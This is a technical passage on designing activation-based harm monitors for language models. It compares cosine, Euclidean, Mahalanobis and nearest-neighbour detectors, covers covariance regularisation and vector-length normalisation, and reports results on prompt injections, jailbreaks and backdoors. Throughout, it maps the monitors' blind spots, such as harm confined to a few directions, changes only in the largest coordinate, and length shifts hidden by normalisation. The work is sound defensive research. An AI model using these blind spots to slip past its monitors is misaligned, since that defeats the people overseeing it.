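Centring, or subtracting the reference set's mean, is the simplest remedy for cosine, though it can't help Euclidean distance. To see how far it goes, take a coordinate with a mean of 180, as in XLNet, and suppose that its standard deviation is 10. A second coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two activations agree in the first coordinate and lie on opposite sides of the mean in the second, three standard deviations out each way:

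| Treatment | First activation | Second activation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (190, 3) | (190, −3) | 0.9995 |
| Subtract the mean | (10, 3) | (10, −3) | 0.83 |
| Subtract the mean, then divide by the standard deviation | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | −0.8 |

Centring removes the constant part of the rogue coordinate, but its variation still makes the two activations look alike. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which keeps that variation from dominating the comparison.

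Timkey and van Schijndel saw the same difference in real models. They checked how well cosines matched human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Centring helped in most cases but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue coordinates varied widely. Standardising worked best and improved every layer except some early ones in BERT. Rating word pairs is very different from detecting harm, so this ranking of the remedies may not carry over to monitors.

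Both remedies have drawbacks. After centring, activations close to the mean have almost arbitrary directions. Two activations that lie 0.01 from the mean on opposite sides have a cosine of −1, although they are practically the same point. The mean also depends on the reference set. If that set is English conversation and the traffic shifts to computer code, the new activations may share an offset that subtracting the mean doesn't remove.

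Standardising gives every coordinate the same influence, including those that rarely vary, even if their variation is only noise. It also rescales each coordinate separately, so coordinates that vary together can still form a dominant direction. For example, if a hundred coordinates with a standard deviation of 1 all rise and fall together, they form a direction with a standard deviation of 10. Only full whitening, described in the previous section, would remove that dominance.

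Massive activations can also cause standardising to create blind spots. Suppose one token in a hundred has a value of 2,622 in some coordinate and the others are near zero. That coordinate's standard deviation is then about 261. If an ordinary token moves by 10, which is 50 times the median size, its standardised value changes by only 0.04. The builder should therefore remove the extreme tokens before computing means and standard deviations.

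Excluding these tokens from scoring as well prevents the pooling problem. Dropping the first token is easy and probably loses little information, since in most prompts it can't carry information about anything that follows. Full stops and newlines are harder to handle because models differ in which ones they affect, and McClendon and colleagues found that the sink is not always at the first position. A rule based on size, such as Sun, Chen and colleagues' definition, adapts to each model, but it also means that the monitor never checks some tokens. Reading only the last token doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because many prompts end with a full stop or a newline.

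Another option is to remove the directions with the most variance. Parupudi removed the top ten principal components from each model. In the nine models with a dominant coordinate, cosine's rank correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the other measures' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%, so the choice of directions mattered. In the ten other models, removing the top components lowered cosine's correlation slightly, by 0.014, because those components carried useful information. The right number to remove is uncertain. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, following an earlier rule of thumb, and similarity scores from the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still matched human ratings poorly. Removing one worked better in RoBERTa.

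Rank correlation needs no reference set. It replaces each value in an activation with its rank among the other values in the same activation, and then correlates the ranks. A coordinate at 2,622 gets the top rank, and would still get it at 30 if no other coordinate were larger. This protects the score from rogue coordinates but creates a new blind spot, since a harmful change that only enlarges the largest coordinate doesn't change the score. Timkey and van Schijndel found that ranks improved on plain cosine in all layers of all four models, though often by less than standardising did. Manhattan distance, which adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones, is a milder alternative. It gave about half the gain that ranks did in Parupudi's comparison.

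### Whether the original scales mean anything

Standardising assumes that the original scales of the coordinates are arbitrary, so a monitor can discard them. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, by Harald Steck and two colleagues, proves that this is true for some models, as in the earlier example of films and viewers. Whether training leaves the scales arbitrary depends on the penalty it uses to keep the learned numbers small.

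A simple recommendation model learns two matrices, A and B, and its predictions depend only on the product ABᵀ. If the penalty also applies only to the product, multiplying each column of A by any nonzero number and dividing the matching column of B by the same number changes neither the predictions nor the penalty. If there are as many coordinates as items, one choice of these numbers makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the solution is unique except for rotations, which don't affect cosines. But Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are the best measure of similarity.

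Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from the training, not from cosine. If training forces every vector to have length one, rescaling a coordinate would break that constraint, so the ambiguity disappears. Normalising the vectors after training is too late, because the arbitrary scales have already affected their directions. This defence doesn't help much with building a monitor, because the builder usually has to use the model as it is. Bouhsine also accepts that the warning applies to deep networks trained without such a constraint.

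Steck and colleagues prove their result only for linear models, though they expect it to extend to deep ones. Their exact argument fails in a transformer's residual stream, because enlarging one coordinate makes RMSNorm shrink all the others in the copy that the next step receives, and changing the weights can't undo this in general. Still, the coordinates' scales depend heavily on training settings that have little to do with meaning, such as weight decay, which steadily shrinks a model's weights during training. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues switched weight decay off, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 10.1 to 10.4. McClendon and colleagues found that the peak size of massive activations is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay, so four times as much decay would reduce it by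 about half. A raw cosine or Euclidean distance that includes the coordinates with massive activations therefore partly reflects the weight decay setting.

### When a dropped coordinate carries the signal

The builder should check what a coordinate does before dropping it. A coordinate can be essential to the model and still be useless to a monitor. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on a set of reasoning and reading tasks fell from 69% to 37%. When they set those activations to their average values instead, accuracy didn't change. The model depends on these activations, but their values are nearly the same for every text, so a monitor that ignores them should lose little accuracy on ordinary inputs.

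Coordinates that are large at most tokens can hold more information. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median size was in the top 1% of all values, and found between 4 and 38 per model. Setting the 38 in Qwen-14B to zero reduced its next-token accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2%, and zeroing 12 in Llama-3-8B reduced accuracy from 49.2% to 41.8%. In Gemma-9B, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never reduced accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

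In most of the models, these coordinates push the prediction towards common words. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outliers in Pythia-12B and zeroed everything else, the model predicted 195 different tokens over 50,000 texts, most often "the". The finding that rogue coordinates hardly affected GPT-2 doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed coordinates one at a time in a much smaller model. Whether a common word comes next is probably irrelevant to most kinds of harm, but it could help a monitor detect a model that is about to write in code or produce a string of random characters. Most of the last-layer outliers were not outliers in earlier layers, so a list of outliers made at one layer doesn't apply to another.

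Rogue coordinates can also affect the model indirectly. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* points out that they dominate the number that normalisation divides by, so a small relative change in one of them changes every other coordinate the next step receives. A monitor that drops the rogue coordinate doesn't detect this change until a later layer, if at all.

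A builder who has some harmful examples can test whether to drop the coordinate by comparing the detector's recall with and without it at the same false positive rate. Without such examples, it is safer to give the coordinate its own score than to delete it. If the coordinate normally averages 180 with a standard deviation of 10, a value of 240 is six standard deviations above the mean and worth an alarm, even though the main score ignores it. Each additional score adds false alarms, so this is practical for a handful of coordinates but not for hundreds.

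## Fitting a Mahalanobis detector

Standardising corrects for how much each coordinate varies on its own. Mahalanobis distance also corrects for how the coordinates vary together, which requires estimating a full covariance matrix. With thousands of coordinates, that estimate is often poor, and the distance magnifies the errors in it.

### The procedure

The builder starts with activations from the reference set, all from the same layer and pooled in the same way, and sets some of them aside. Five steps follow:

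1. Average the n remaining activations x_1, ..., x_n to get the mean m.
2. Compute their covariance matrix, S = ((x_1 − m)(x_1 − m)ᵀ + ... + (x_n − m)(x_n − m)ᵀ) / (n − 1).
3. Regularise S, which means adjusting it so that no direction has a variance at or near zero.
4. Invert the result.
5. Score the activations set aside, using (x − m)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m), and choose a threshold that flags an acceptable share of them, such as 5%.

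Scoring a new activation with 4,096 coordinates takes about 17 million multiplications. A model with eight billion parameters does roughly 500 times as many for every token, so the detector adds little computation.

The score is the sum given earlier, in which each principal direction i adds y_i²/λ_i, the squared deviation along that direction divided by its variance. A deviation of 1 adds 0.01 along a direction with a variance of 100, but 100 along a direction with a variance of 0.01. Directions in which normal activations hardly vary therefore get the most weight, and if the builder has underestimated their variances, ordinary activations will get high scores.

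### More coordinates than examples

Suppose the builder has 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each. Just as three points lie in a two-dimensional plane, 1,000 points span at most 999 independent directions around their mean. The estimated variance is exactly zero in the remaining directions, of which there are at least 3,097. New activations from normal use will almost certainly deviate a little along those directions, and the formula then divides by zero.

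Having more examples than coordinates makes S invertible, but not necessarily accurate. Take Gaussian data whose true variance is 1 in every direction. With 8,192 examples in 4,096 dimensions, random matrix theory predicts estimated variances from about 0.09 to 2.9. The direction with the smallest estimated variance then gets a weight of about 12 instead of 1, purely by chance.

The examples used to fit the detector also look more normal than new ones, because the fit adapts to them. In the case just described, the fitted examples have an average squared distance of just under 4,096, while new normal examples average about 8,200. A threshold based on the fitted examples would flag practically all new traffic. Even with 165,000 examples, a threshold that flags 5% of the fitted examples would flag about 30% of new ones. The procedure therefore sets some activations aside for choosing the threshold.

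### Ridge and shrinkage

A ridge is a constant r that the builder adds to the variance of every direction, so each term becomes y_i²/(λ_i + r). Directions with an estimated variance of zero then get a finite weight of 1/r. The ridge also makes the detector less sensitive to deviations along low-variance directions. Without a ridge, a deviation of 0.5 along a direction with a variance of 0.01 adds 0.25/0.01 = 25 to the score. With a ridge of 1, it adds 0.25/1.01, or about 0.25. Along a direction with a variance of 100, the same ridge changes the term by only about 1%. The ridge reduces sensitivity whether a direction's true variance is low or only its sample estimate is low.

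In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of ridge can matter. One of their detectors scores the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to rebuild. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many, then tries to rebuild it from those features. They divided about 165,000 safe examples into clusters and fitted a covariance matrix in each. For the language model Ministral 8B, the clusters averaged 3,300 examples, fewer than the 4,096 coordinates. With a ridge of 0.0001, the AUROC was 0.426, worse than guessing. It rose to 0.653 with a ridge of 0.01, 0.885 with 0.1 and 0.890 with 1. For Gemma 4 26B, it fell from 0.785 with the smallest ridge to 0.749 with the largest. A simpler score that needed no covariance matrix for each cluster beat the best ridge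 on all six models they tested, though on one of them by only 0.001.

When Chen and colleagues instead fitted one covariance matrix to all 165,000 raw activations, the smallest ridge they tried, 0.00001, worked best on every model. A small ridge is expected here, since there were now at least 40 examples per coordinate. But they chose the ridge by AUROC, which requires harmful examples to compute. A builder who has only safe data can choose the ridge that makes held-out activations most likely, but it may not be the one that best separates harmful from normal use.

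A ridge also depends on the units of the activations. The typical size of a coordinate differed by a factor of up to 34 between the six models, so variances could differ by a factor of more than 1,000. A ridge that does nothing in one model may swamp most directions in another. Shrinkage avoids this by setting the ridge in proportion to the data:

S_α = (1 − α)S + αvI

Here v is the average variance over all directions, I is the identity matrix, and α lies between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 keeps the original estimate, while α = 1 gives every direction variance v. In the second case, the squared distance is the squared Euclidean distance divided by v, so the detector ranks activations exactly as Euclidean distance would. Values of α in between give a measure between Euclidean distance and the Mahalanobis distance based on the original estimate.

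Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published a formula in 2004 that computes α from the reference set. It is designed to minimize the expected squared error in the covariance matrix. That error comes mostly from the large variances, but a Mahalanobis detector is most sensitive to errors in the small ones, so the formula's α isn't necessarily the best for detection.

Rogue coordinates make shrinkage riskier because they inflate the average variance, v. In the three-coordinate model, the variances are 100, 1 and 0.01, so v is 33.7. Shrinking by 10% raises the smallest variance from 0.01 to about 3.4. Activation B deviates only in the coordinate with that variance, so its distance falls from 10 to 0.54. Standardising every coordinate before shrinking prevents this, since all three variances are then 1.

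### Ignoring the correlations

A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers. Diagonal Mahalanobis distance treats the coordinates as uncorrelated and uses only their 4,096 variances, so a few hundred examples can be enough to fit it. It is the same as standardising each coordinate and then taking the Euclidean distance.

Using only the diagonal of the covariance matrix creates a blind spot for changes that break a correlation. Suppose two coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, so they nearly always rise and fall together. If an activation is 1 above the mean in one coordinate and 1 below it in the other, its diagonal distance is 1.4, which is unremarkable. Its full Mahalanobis distance is 14.1, because the difference between the two coordinates normally varies very little.

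*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) uses the diagonal form with 200 clean examples. Its detector reads the last token of the prompt and computes the change in the residual stream from each layer to the next. These differences exclude any value that an earlier layer added and the current layer leaves unchanged, such as a massive activation in the middle layers. The detector computes a diagonal distance for each layer's difference, standardises it, and combines the 28 to 48 layer scores in a second Mahalanobis distance, this time with a full covariance matrix and Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. Two hundred examples are enough to estimate correlations between 48 layers, but not between thousands of coordinates.

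The detector was tested on four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It flagged all the prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the model has to process, when the planted instruction was ordinary text. When the instruction was code hidden among questions about code, the detector flagged between 43% and 100%, depending on the model. The injection tests compared each document with a copy containing the injection, so a difference in subject or style between the two groups can't explain the results. Such a difference might partly explain why the detector caught 92% to 100% of one type of jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. Those prompts asked the model to play a role and were unlike the plain instructions in the reference set. The detector was also tested on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a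 model and sets off with a trigger. It missed an average of 0.7% to 4.2% of triggered attacks, excluding two models that had begun to misbehave without the trigger.

Min and colleagues set the threshold by leaving out each of the 200 examples in turn, refitting the covariance of the layer scores and scoring the example left out. They aimed to flag 10% of clean inputs, but the detector flagged between 12.5% and 22%. They attribute the excess to chance variation in a small sample. Some of it is probably systematic, because the refitting they describe doesn't include the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate. For 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates, that omission alone makes the squared distance about 83 higher on average for a new example than for one used in the fit. This difference is nearly one standard deviation of the squared distance.

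### Small signals among thousands of terms

Even with a perfect covariance matrix, a Mahalanobis detector can miss a large deviation in one direction, because the squared distance also sums the normal variation in every other direction. For Gaussian activations in 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90.5. A shift of five standard deviations along one direction adds only 25, so a monitor that flags 5% of normal activations would catch fewer than 9% of the shifted ones.

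This dilution of the signal is worse when a change affects fewer directions. A change in a single direction has to be 13.5 standard deviations to raise the squared distance by 181, which is twice the squared distance's own standard deviation. A change spread equally across all 4,096 directions needs to be only 0.21 standard deviations in each. Mahalanobis distance is therefore suited to detecting harm that shifts the whole activation slightly, and has a blind spot for harm confined to a few directions. Keeping fewer directions helps if they include the one that changes. With 100 directions, the detector would catch the same five-standard-deviation shift about half the time.

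Sparse features can have the same problem. Chen and colleagues prove this with an artificial example in which one feature perfectly separates safe from harmful inputs. Each of D other features switches on at random with probability 1/√D and value D^(−1/8), whether the input is safe or harmful. A distance that uses only the informative feature has an AUROC of 1, but if it uses every feature, its AUROC falls towards 0.5 as D grows.

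At D = 16,384, the number of features in their autoencoders, about 128 irrelevant features are on at any time, each with a value of 0.3. The distance in their proof, which adds up absolute differences, then gives an AUROC of about 0.65. Mahalanobis distance would do even worse, at about 0.51, because a feature that is rarely on has a small variance. Each irrelevant feature that switches on therefore adds 127 to the squared distance, while the harmful input's deviation in the informative feature adds only about 49.

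The experiments are consistent with this, at least for the two largest models. Restricting a sum of absolute differences to the 50 features most often active in safe use raised AUROC from 0.781 to 0.900 for GPT-oss 20B, and restricting it to 25 features raised AUROC from 0.766 to 0.856 for Gemma 4 26B. In the other four models, a similar restriction changed AUROC by at most 0.014.

### The shell of typical distances

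If squared distances cluster around 4,096, distances cluster around 64, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Normal activations therefore lie in a thin shell around the mean, and hardly any are close to the mean. The shell's radius is about √d in d dimensions, but its thickness stays almost the same as d grows, so the shell becomes thinner relative to its radius.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, found such a shell in sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to represent a whole text. They embedded 10,000 harmless instructions as vectors with 1,024 coordinates, and the distances from the mean closely followed the distribution expected for Gaussian data.

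A monitor that flags only large distances treats an activation at the centre of the shell as normal, although normal use never produces one. Also flagging distances below a minimum would catch such activations. It would not catch harmful activations in the shell itself, which have typical distances but may lie in an unusual direction.

In one test by Ganguly and colleagues, on 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.944 and Euclidean distance 0.733, so correcting for the covariance helped a great deal. But in their wider comparison, on twelve sets of harmful prompts, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.22 to 0.73. On every set, catching 95% of the harmful prompts would have meant flagging more than 95% of the safe ones.

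The paper doesn't explain the gap between the two results. An AUROC of 0.22 means harmful prompts were usually closer to the mean than safe ones. The lowest AUROCs were mostly for sets of direct harmful requests. Such requests are often short and grammatical, and the safe data combined several collections of instructions and conversations, so the harmful prompts may have been less varied. Reversing the detector's score would raise the AUROC of 0.22 to 0.78, but it would also lower the 0.73 on the toxic posts to 0.27.

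### Results on model activations

Sentence embeddings come from models trained to place similar texts close together, so results on them may not hold for a chat model's activations. Chen and colleagues tested activations directly, reading them at the last token of each model's response. The harmful examples were requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks. The table gives the AUROC of a single Mahalanobis distance and the recall of three detectors at a 5% false positive rate. The mixture models normal use with several centres, and the linear probe was trained with harmful examples.

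| Model | Mahalanobis AUROC | Mahalanobis recall | Mixture recall | Probe recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 26.4% | 34.3% | 87.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 45.8% | 66.4% | 96.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.913 | 40.9% | 38.1% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 45.8% | 63.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 42.1% | 72.5% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 64.1% | 62.4% | 94.2% |

These AUROCs are far better than those for sentence embeddings, but in five of the six models Mahalanobis distance missed more than half of the harmful examples. The probe's advantage would presumably shrink for kinds of harm absent from its training data.

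Mahalanobis distance did no better on sparse features. In another comparison, Chen and colleagues kept only the features that were most often active in safe use, divided the safe examples into clusters, and measured the distance from each new example to the nearest cluster's centre. They tried three distances and reported the best AUROC for each:

| Model | Sum of absolute differences | Euclidean | Mahalanobis |
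|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.745 | 0.749 | 0.743 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.902 | 0.885 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.937 | 0.931 | 0.848 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.770 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.851 | 0.883 | 0.860 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.762 | 0.727 | 0.785 |

Mahalanobis distance came last on four models and first only on Gemma. Chen and colleagues write that it also trailed both simpler distances on GPT-oss, but in their figures it falls between the two. The likely cause of its poor results is again a poor covariance estimate. The largest ridge they tried worked best on every model except Gemma, and with the smallest ridge the AUROC fell to between 0.56 and 0.81. A feature that is almost always off in a cluster has near-zero variance there, so a harmless input that switches it on can get a very high score.

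The contents of the reference set can matter more than the choice of distance. When Chen and colleagues added harmless test examples from two sources missing from the reference set, the AUROC of their simplest detector, which adds up absolute differences, fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. After they rescaled the scores in each cluster using 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones, the AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986. But the detector no longer relied on safe data alone, because the rescaling used about 3,000 harmful examples.

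A reference set can also be too broad. When Ganguly and colleagues used a "safe" set that contained a lot of profanity and tried to detect slightly worse responses to the same prompts, every method they tested had an AUROC of about 0.5.

### Which directions do the work

Because the score is a sum over principal directions, a builder can test each part of the spectrum separately. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz did this for a range of image models in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2026). (OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the data used for fitting.) They fitted detectors on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested them on unfamiliar images. For each direction, they measured how much more it added to the score, on average, for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. They also recomputed the error rate using only the K directions with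 the most variance, and then only the K with the least.

The best directions to keep depended on the model. Some models reached nearly their best error rate with a small number of high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. One vision transformer did best when the detector used mainly its low-variance directions, much like the small image classifier that Kamoi and Kobayashi studied. These results are evidence against any fixed rule for choosing which directions to keep, including keeping 95% of the variance.

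A large average difference in many directions didn't guarantee few errors. One version of the image model BEiTv2 had larger differences than another version but detected unfamiliar images no better. The average can be high because a few images have very high scores, while the rest score in the same range as normal images. Detection also depends on how widely the scores of normal images vary.

All of this evidence comes from image models. For language models, Min and colleagues write that the most useful signals lie in low-variance coordinates, but Chen and colleagues' results with large ridges suggest that low-variance directions can also be mostly noise. A builder with a few dozen harmful examples can run the same test on a language model with little compute, since it only requires fitting the detector once and then adding up different subsets of the terms.

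### More than one centre

As an earlier example showed, a single Mahalanobis distance gives its lowest score to an activation midway between the clusters of programming requests and recipes. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 and a centre 10 units from that activation, the activation is ten standard deviations from both centres.

Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2018 for image classifiers. Each class k has its own mean m_k, and all classes share one covariance matrix S_w, which describes how examples vary around the mean of their own class. The score is the smallest squared distance to any class:

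min over k of (x − m_k)ᵀ S_w⁻¹ (x − m_k)

Sharing one covariance matrix across classes lets every example help estimate it, but assumes that all classes spread out in the same way. Unlike ImageNet, chat traffic has no class labels, so the builder of a language model monitor has to label topics or find clusters automatically. Common clustering methods use Euclidean distance, so rogue coordinates may determine which requests are grouped together.

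Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Jie Ren and colleagues introduced in 2021, subtracts the squared distance d_0² from a single fit to all the normal data:

min over k of (d_k² − d_0²)

Suppose the classes differ along only 50 of 4,096 directions. Along the other 4,046, every class has the same mean and variance as the full dataset, so those terms are identical in d_k² and d_0² and the subtraction cancels them. This reduces dilution by removing a lot of noise, but it also removes any signal in those directions. If an activation lies 20 standard deviations from the mean along one of them, that adds 400 to the ordinary squared distance and nothing to the relative one. Relative distance is therefore a poor choice for detecting harm unrelated to the differences between topics.

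In the image models that Janiak and colleagues tested, relative distance helped most when a model had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet. For twelve models trained on ImageNet, the two distances had the same average error rate, 37.2%. This rate is the share of one group of images that the detector misclassifies when it classifies 95% of the other group correctly. Scaling all activations to length one beforehand, as in *Mahalanobis++*, lowered both rates to about 36%.

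Ganguly and colleagues also tried relative distance on sentence embeddings. Its AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.65 on the same twelve sets of harmful prompts. Their data had no classes, so they used a random subset of the safe texts as a single class. A random subset has nearly the same mean and covariance as the full set, so the distances to the two nearly cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The result is therefore little evidence of how relative distance performs with real classes.

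A Gaussian mixture describes normal use as several bell-shaped clusters, each with its own centre, spread and share of the data. Its score is the negative logarithm of the probability density at x, which accounts for each cluster's spread and share. The mixtures in Chen and colleagues' comparison had diagonal covariances and 10 to 100 clusters. In the table of recall figures, they caught more harm than a single Mahalanobis distance in four of the six models, by 30 percentage points on GPT-oss 20B. Modelling several clusters apparently helped more there than modelling the correlations between coordinates.

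### Nearest neighbours

A detector can also score an activation by its distance to the k-th nearest reference example, without using centres or covariances. This works for clusters of any shape, but the detector has to store the reference set and search it for every new activation. The builder also still has to choose a distance for the search, so the blind spots of cosine or Euclidean distance remain.

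In the twelve image models, nearest neighbours had an average error rate of 40.1%, slightly worse than the 37.2% for Mahalanobis distance. On the sentence embeddings, nearest neighbours had the higher AUROC on 11 of the 12 sets of harmful prompts. Its AUROC was 0.77 to 0.84 on the six sets of toxic or hateful text, but 0.22 to 0.67 on the other six, so it shared much of the weakness of Mahalanobis distance there.

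The main detector in *Trust The Typical* uses nearest neighbours. For each of three embedding models, it computes four measures of how the neighbourhood of a new text overlaps with those of the safe texts. It then fits a model of normal values to the resulting twelve numbers. On a set of offensive social media posts, one version reached an AUROC of 0.994 and flagged 2% of safe texts while catching 95% of the offensive ones. The same version had an AUROC of only 0.61 on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests.

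Two of the four measures depend on the other texts in the test batch. Both use a ball around the new text that extends to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch, and are based on which safe reference texts fall inside. If the new text is a toxic post and the batch contains many similar ones, the ball is small and contains few or no safe texts, which makes the post look suspicious. Without these two measures, the detector had to flag 21% to 35% of safe texts to catch 95% of the harmful ones, compared with about 0.1% to 1.6% with all four. In live traffic, a harmful request usually arrives among harmless ones, so its ball would be larger and the advantage of these measures would probably be smaller.

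Ganguly and colleagues also tried replacing the balls with ellipsoids, using a covariance matrix estimated from each text's neighbours. The ellipsoids became extremely elongated, the distances became unstable, and detection fell almost to chance. A handful of neighbours are too few to determine a covariance matrix in 1,024 dimensions, just as 1,000 examples are too few in 4,096.

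## Deciding whether to keep vector length

Before fitting any of these detectors, the builder can rescale every activation to length one, so that the score depends only on direction. In image classifiers, this often improves Mahalanobis detectors greatly. It also creates a blind spot, because an activation that differs from a normal one only in length becomes identical to it.

### Why activations get longer with depth

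Each step of a transformer adds an update u to the residual stream h, which changes the squared length to

|h + u|² = |h|² + |u|² + 2h·u

The stream gets shorter only if u points against h strongly enough for the last term to outweigh |u|². Figliolia and Millidge (2026) point out in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that a long run of updates is unlikely to do this consistently in high-dimensional spaces.

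Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, work out how vector length grows in a simple case where every layer adds an independent random vector of length one. The cross terms average zero, so after 64 layers the expected squared length is 64 and the length is about 8. If all 64 updates pointed the same way, the length would be 64. Even slight agreement between updates, with a cosine of 0.1 for every pair, raises the squared length to 64 + 64 × 63 × 0.1 ≈ 467 and the length to about 22.

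Real models fall between these cases. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the updates in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. In much of the first half of the model, updates tended to point partly against the stream, and in the second half they pointed partly along it. The stream grew faster than the updates, so most later layers changed it by a smaller proportion.

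Vector length grows more in some models than in others. Across the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analyses, it grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) say that length often grows by several orders of magnitude from a model's input to its last layers.

Some designs limit the growth. nGPT, for example, rescales the stream to length one after every update. Beam, the model from the earlier examples, uses a milder method. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it normalises each step's output before adding it, and divides the running sum of n outputs by √n. If the outputs are equally long, the stream's length stays constant when they are at right angles to one another, but grows eightfold over 64 steps when they all point the same way. Normalising also gives each step's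 output roughly the same length at every token, so a token's vector in Beam should be unusually long mainly when its updates point in similar directions.

Figliolia and Millidge go further and store length separately, as a single number, so that layers read and update only the direction. The stream in a comparable standard model was about 120 times as long as theirs. The recorded length multiplies the model's final scores for possible next tokens, so a larger value makes the prediction more confident. A monitor that reads only the direction vector in such a model would miss this signal.

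Srivastava and Kanan argue that developers shouldn't suppress the growth. Their method regulates what each layer reads and writes but lets the stream grow. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it gave the stream 4 to 100 times the variance of the standard design. They estimate that the model reached the standard model's prediction error with 3.4 times less training compute. Because some designers suppress length and others let it grow, a monitor builder can't reuse one model's length threshold on another.

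### How length gets into the score

The length of the stream vector hardly affects what the next layer computes (see the first section), but it affects how far an update turns the vector. An update of length 3 at right angles to the stream vector turns it by 17 degrees if its length is 10, but by less than 2 degrees if its length is 100.

A monitor that uses Euclidean distance doesn't normalise its input, so length can dominate its score. For example, if it adds squared distances from two layers whose activations typically have lengths of 10 and 100, a 10% deviation at each layer adds 1 from the earlier layer and 100 from the later one, so the later layer supplies 99% of the total. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), which describes a detector for false statements by language models, deals with this by normalising each layer's vector before comparing adjacent layers. Min and colleagues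 standardise each layer's score, which also puts the layers on one scale but keeps differences in length within a layer.

Monitoring more layers may still add little information, because each layer's stream contains all the earlier updates. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measure this overlap with a number that is 1 if all L layers arrange a set of texts in the same way and L if their arrangements are unrelated. Even if all the updates were equally large and uncorrelated, the number would be only 2L/(L + 1), or 1.94 for 32 layers. Fifteen of the sixteen language models they tested scored below this value. The number describes the overall arrangement of the texts, so a particular kind of harm could still be visible at only one layer.

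The sixteenth model, Gemma-3-12b, scored above the reference because of vector length. Gahtan and colleagues had averaged the token vectors in each passage, and at one layer the vector for Gemma's first token was 11 times the typical length. When they scaled every vector to length one before averaging, Gemma fell below the reference too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's vector reached 310 times the typical length. In a 300-token passage, a vector that long contributes more to the average than all the others combined.

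The order of averaging and normalising matters. Take two tokens with vectors (10, 0) and (0, 1). Averaging first and then normalising gives (0.995, 0.0995), which points in nearly the same direction as the longer vector. Normalising first gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), in which both tokens count equally.

A builder can also discard length by accident. In the Qwen3-1.7B experiments in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the saved last-layer states had already passed through the model's final normalisation, while the intervention code acted on the residual stream before that step. A monitor fitted on the saved states could not have used the original lengths.

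### Mahalanobis distance and the Gaussian assumption

The controlled evidence on normalising comes mostly from image classifiers. The usual detector for these models is the one with a mean for each class and a shared covariance matrix, which treats every class as Gaussian. Müller and Hein work out what this implies for length. If x is Gaussian with mean μ, and λ_i is its variance along principal direction i, then

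average of |x|² = |μ|² + λ_1 + λ_2 + ...

variance of |x|² = 2(λ_1² + λ_2² + ...) + 4(λ_1μ_1² + λ_2μ_2² + ...)

When the mean is zero, this gives the thin shell described in the previous section. With 1,024 directions and a variance of 1 in each, nearly all vectors have lengths between 30 and 34.

This conclusion depends on the variance being spread over many directions. In the three-coordinate model, the first coordinate averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, so lengths vary by about 10% even though the data are perfectly Gaussian. The same could happen in a language model with a rogue coordinate. A fair test is therefore to draw random vectors from the fitted Gaussian and compare their lengths with those of the real activations.

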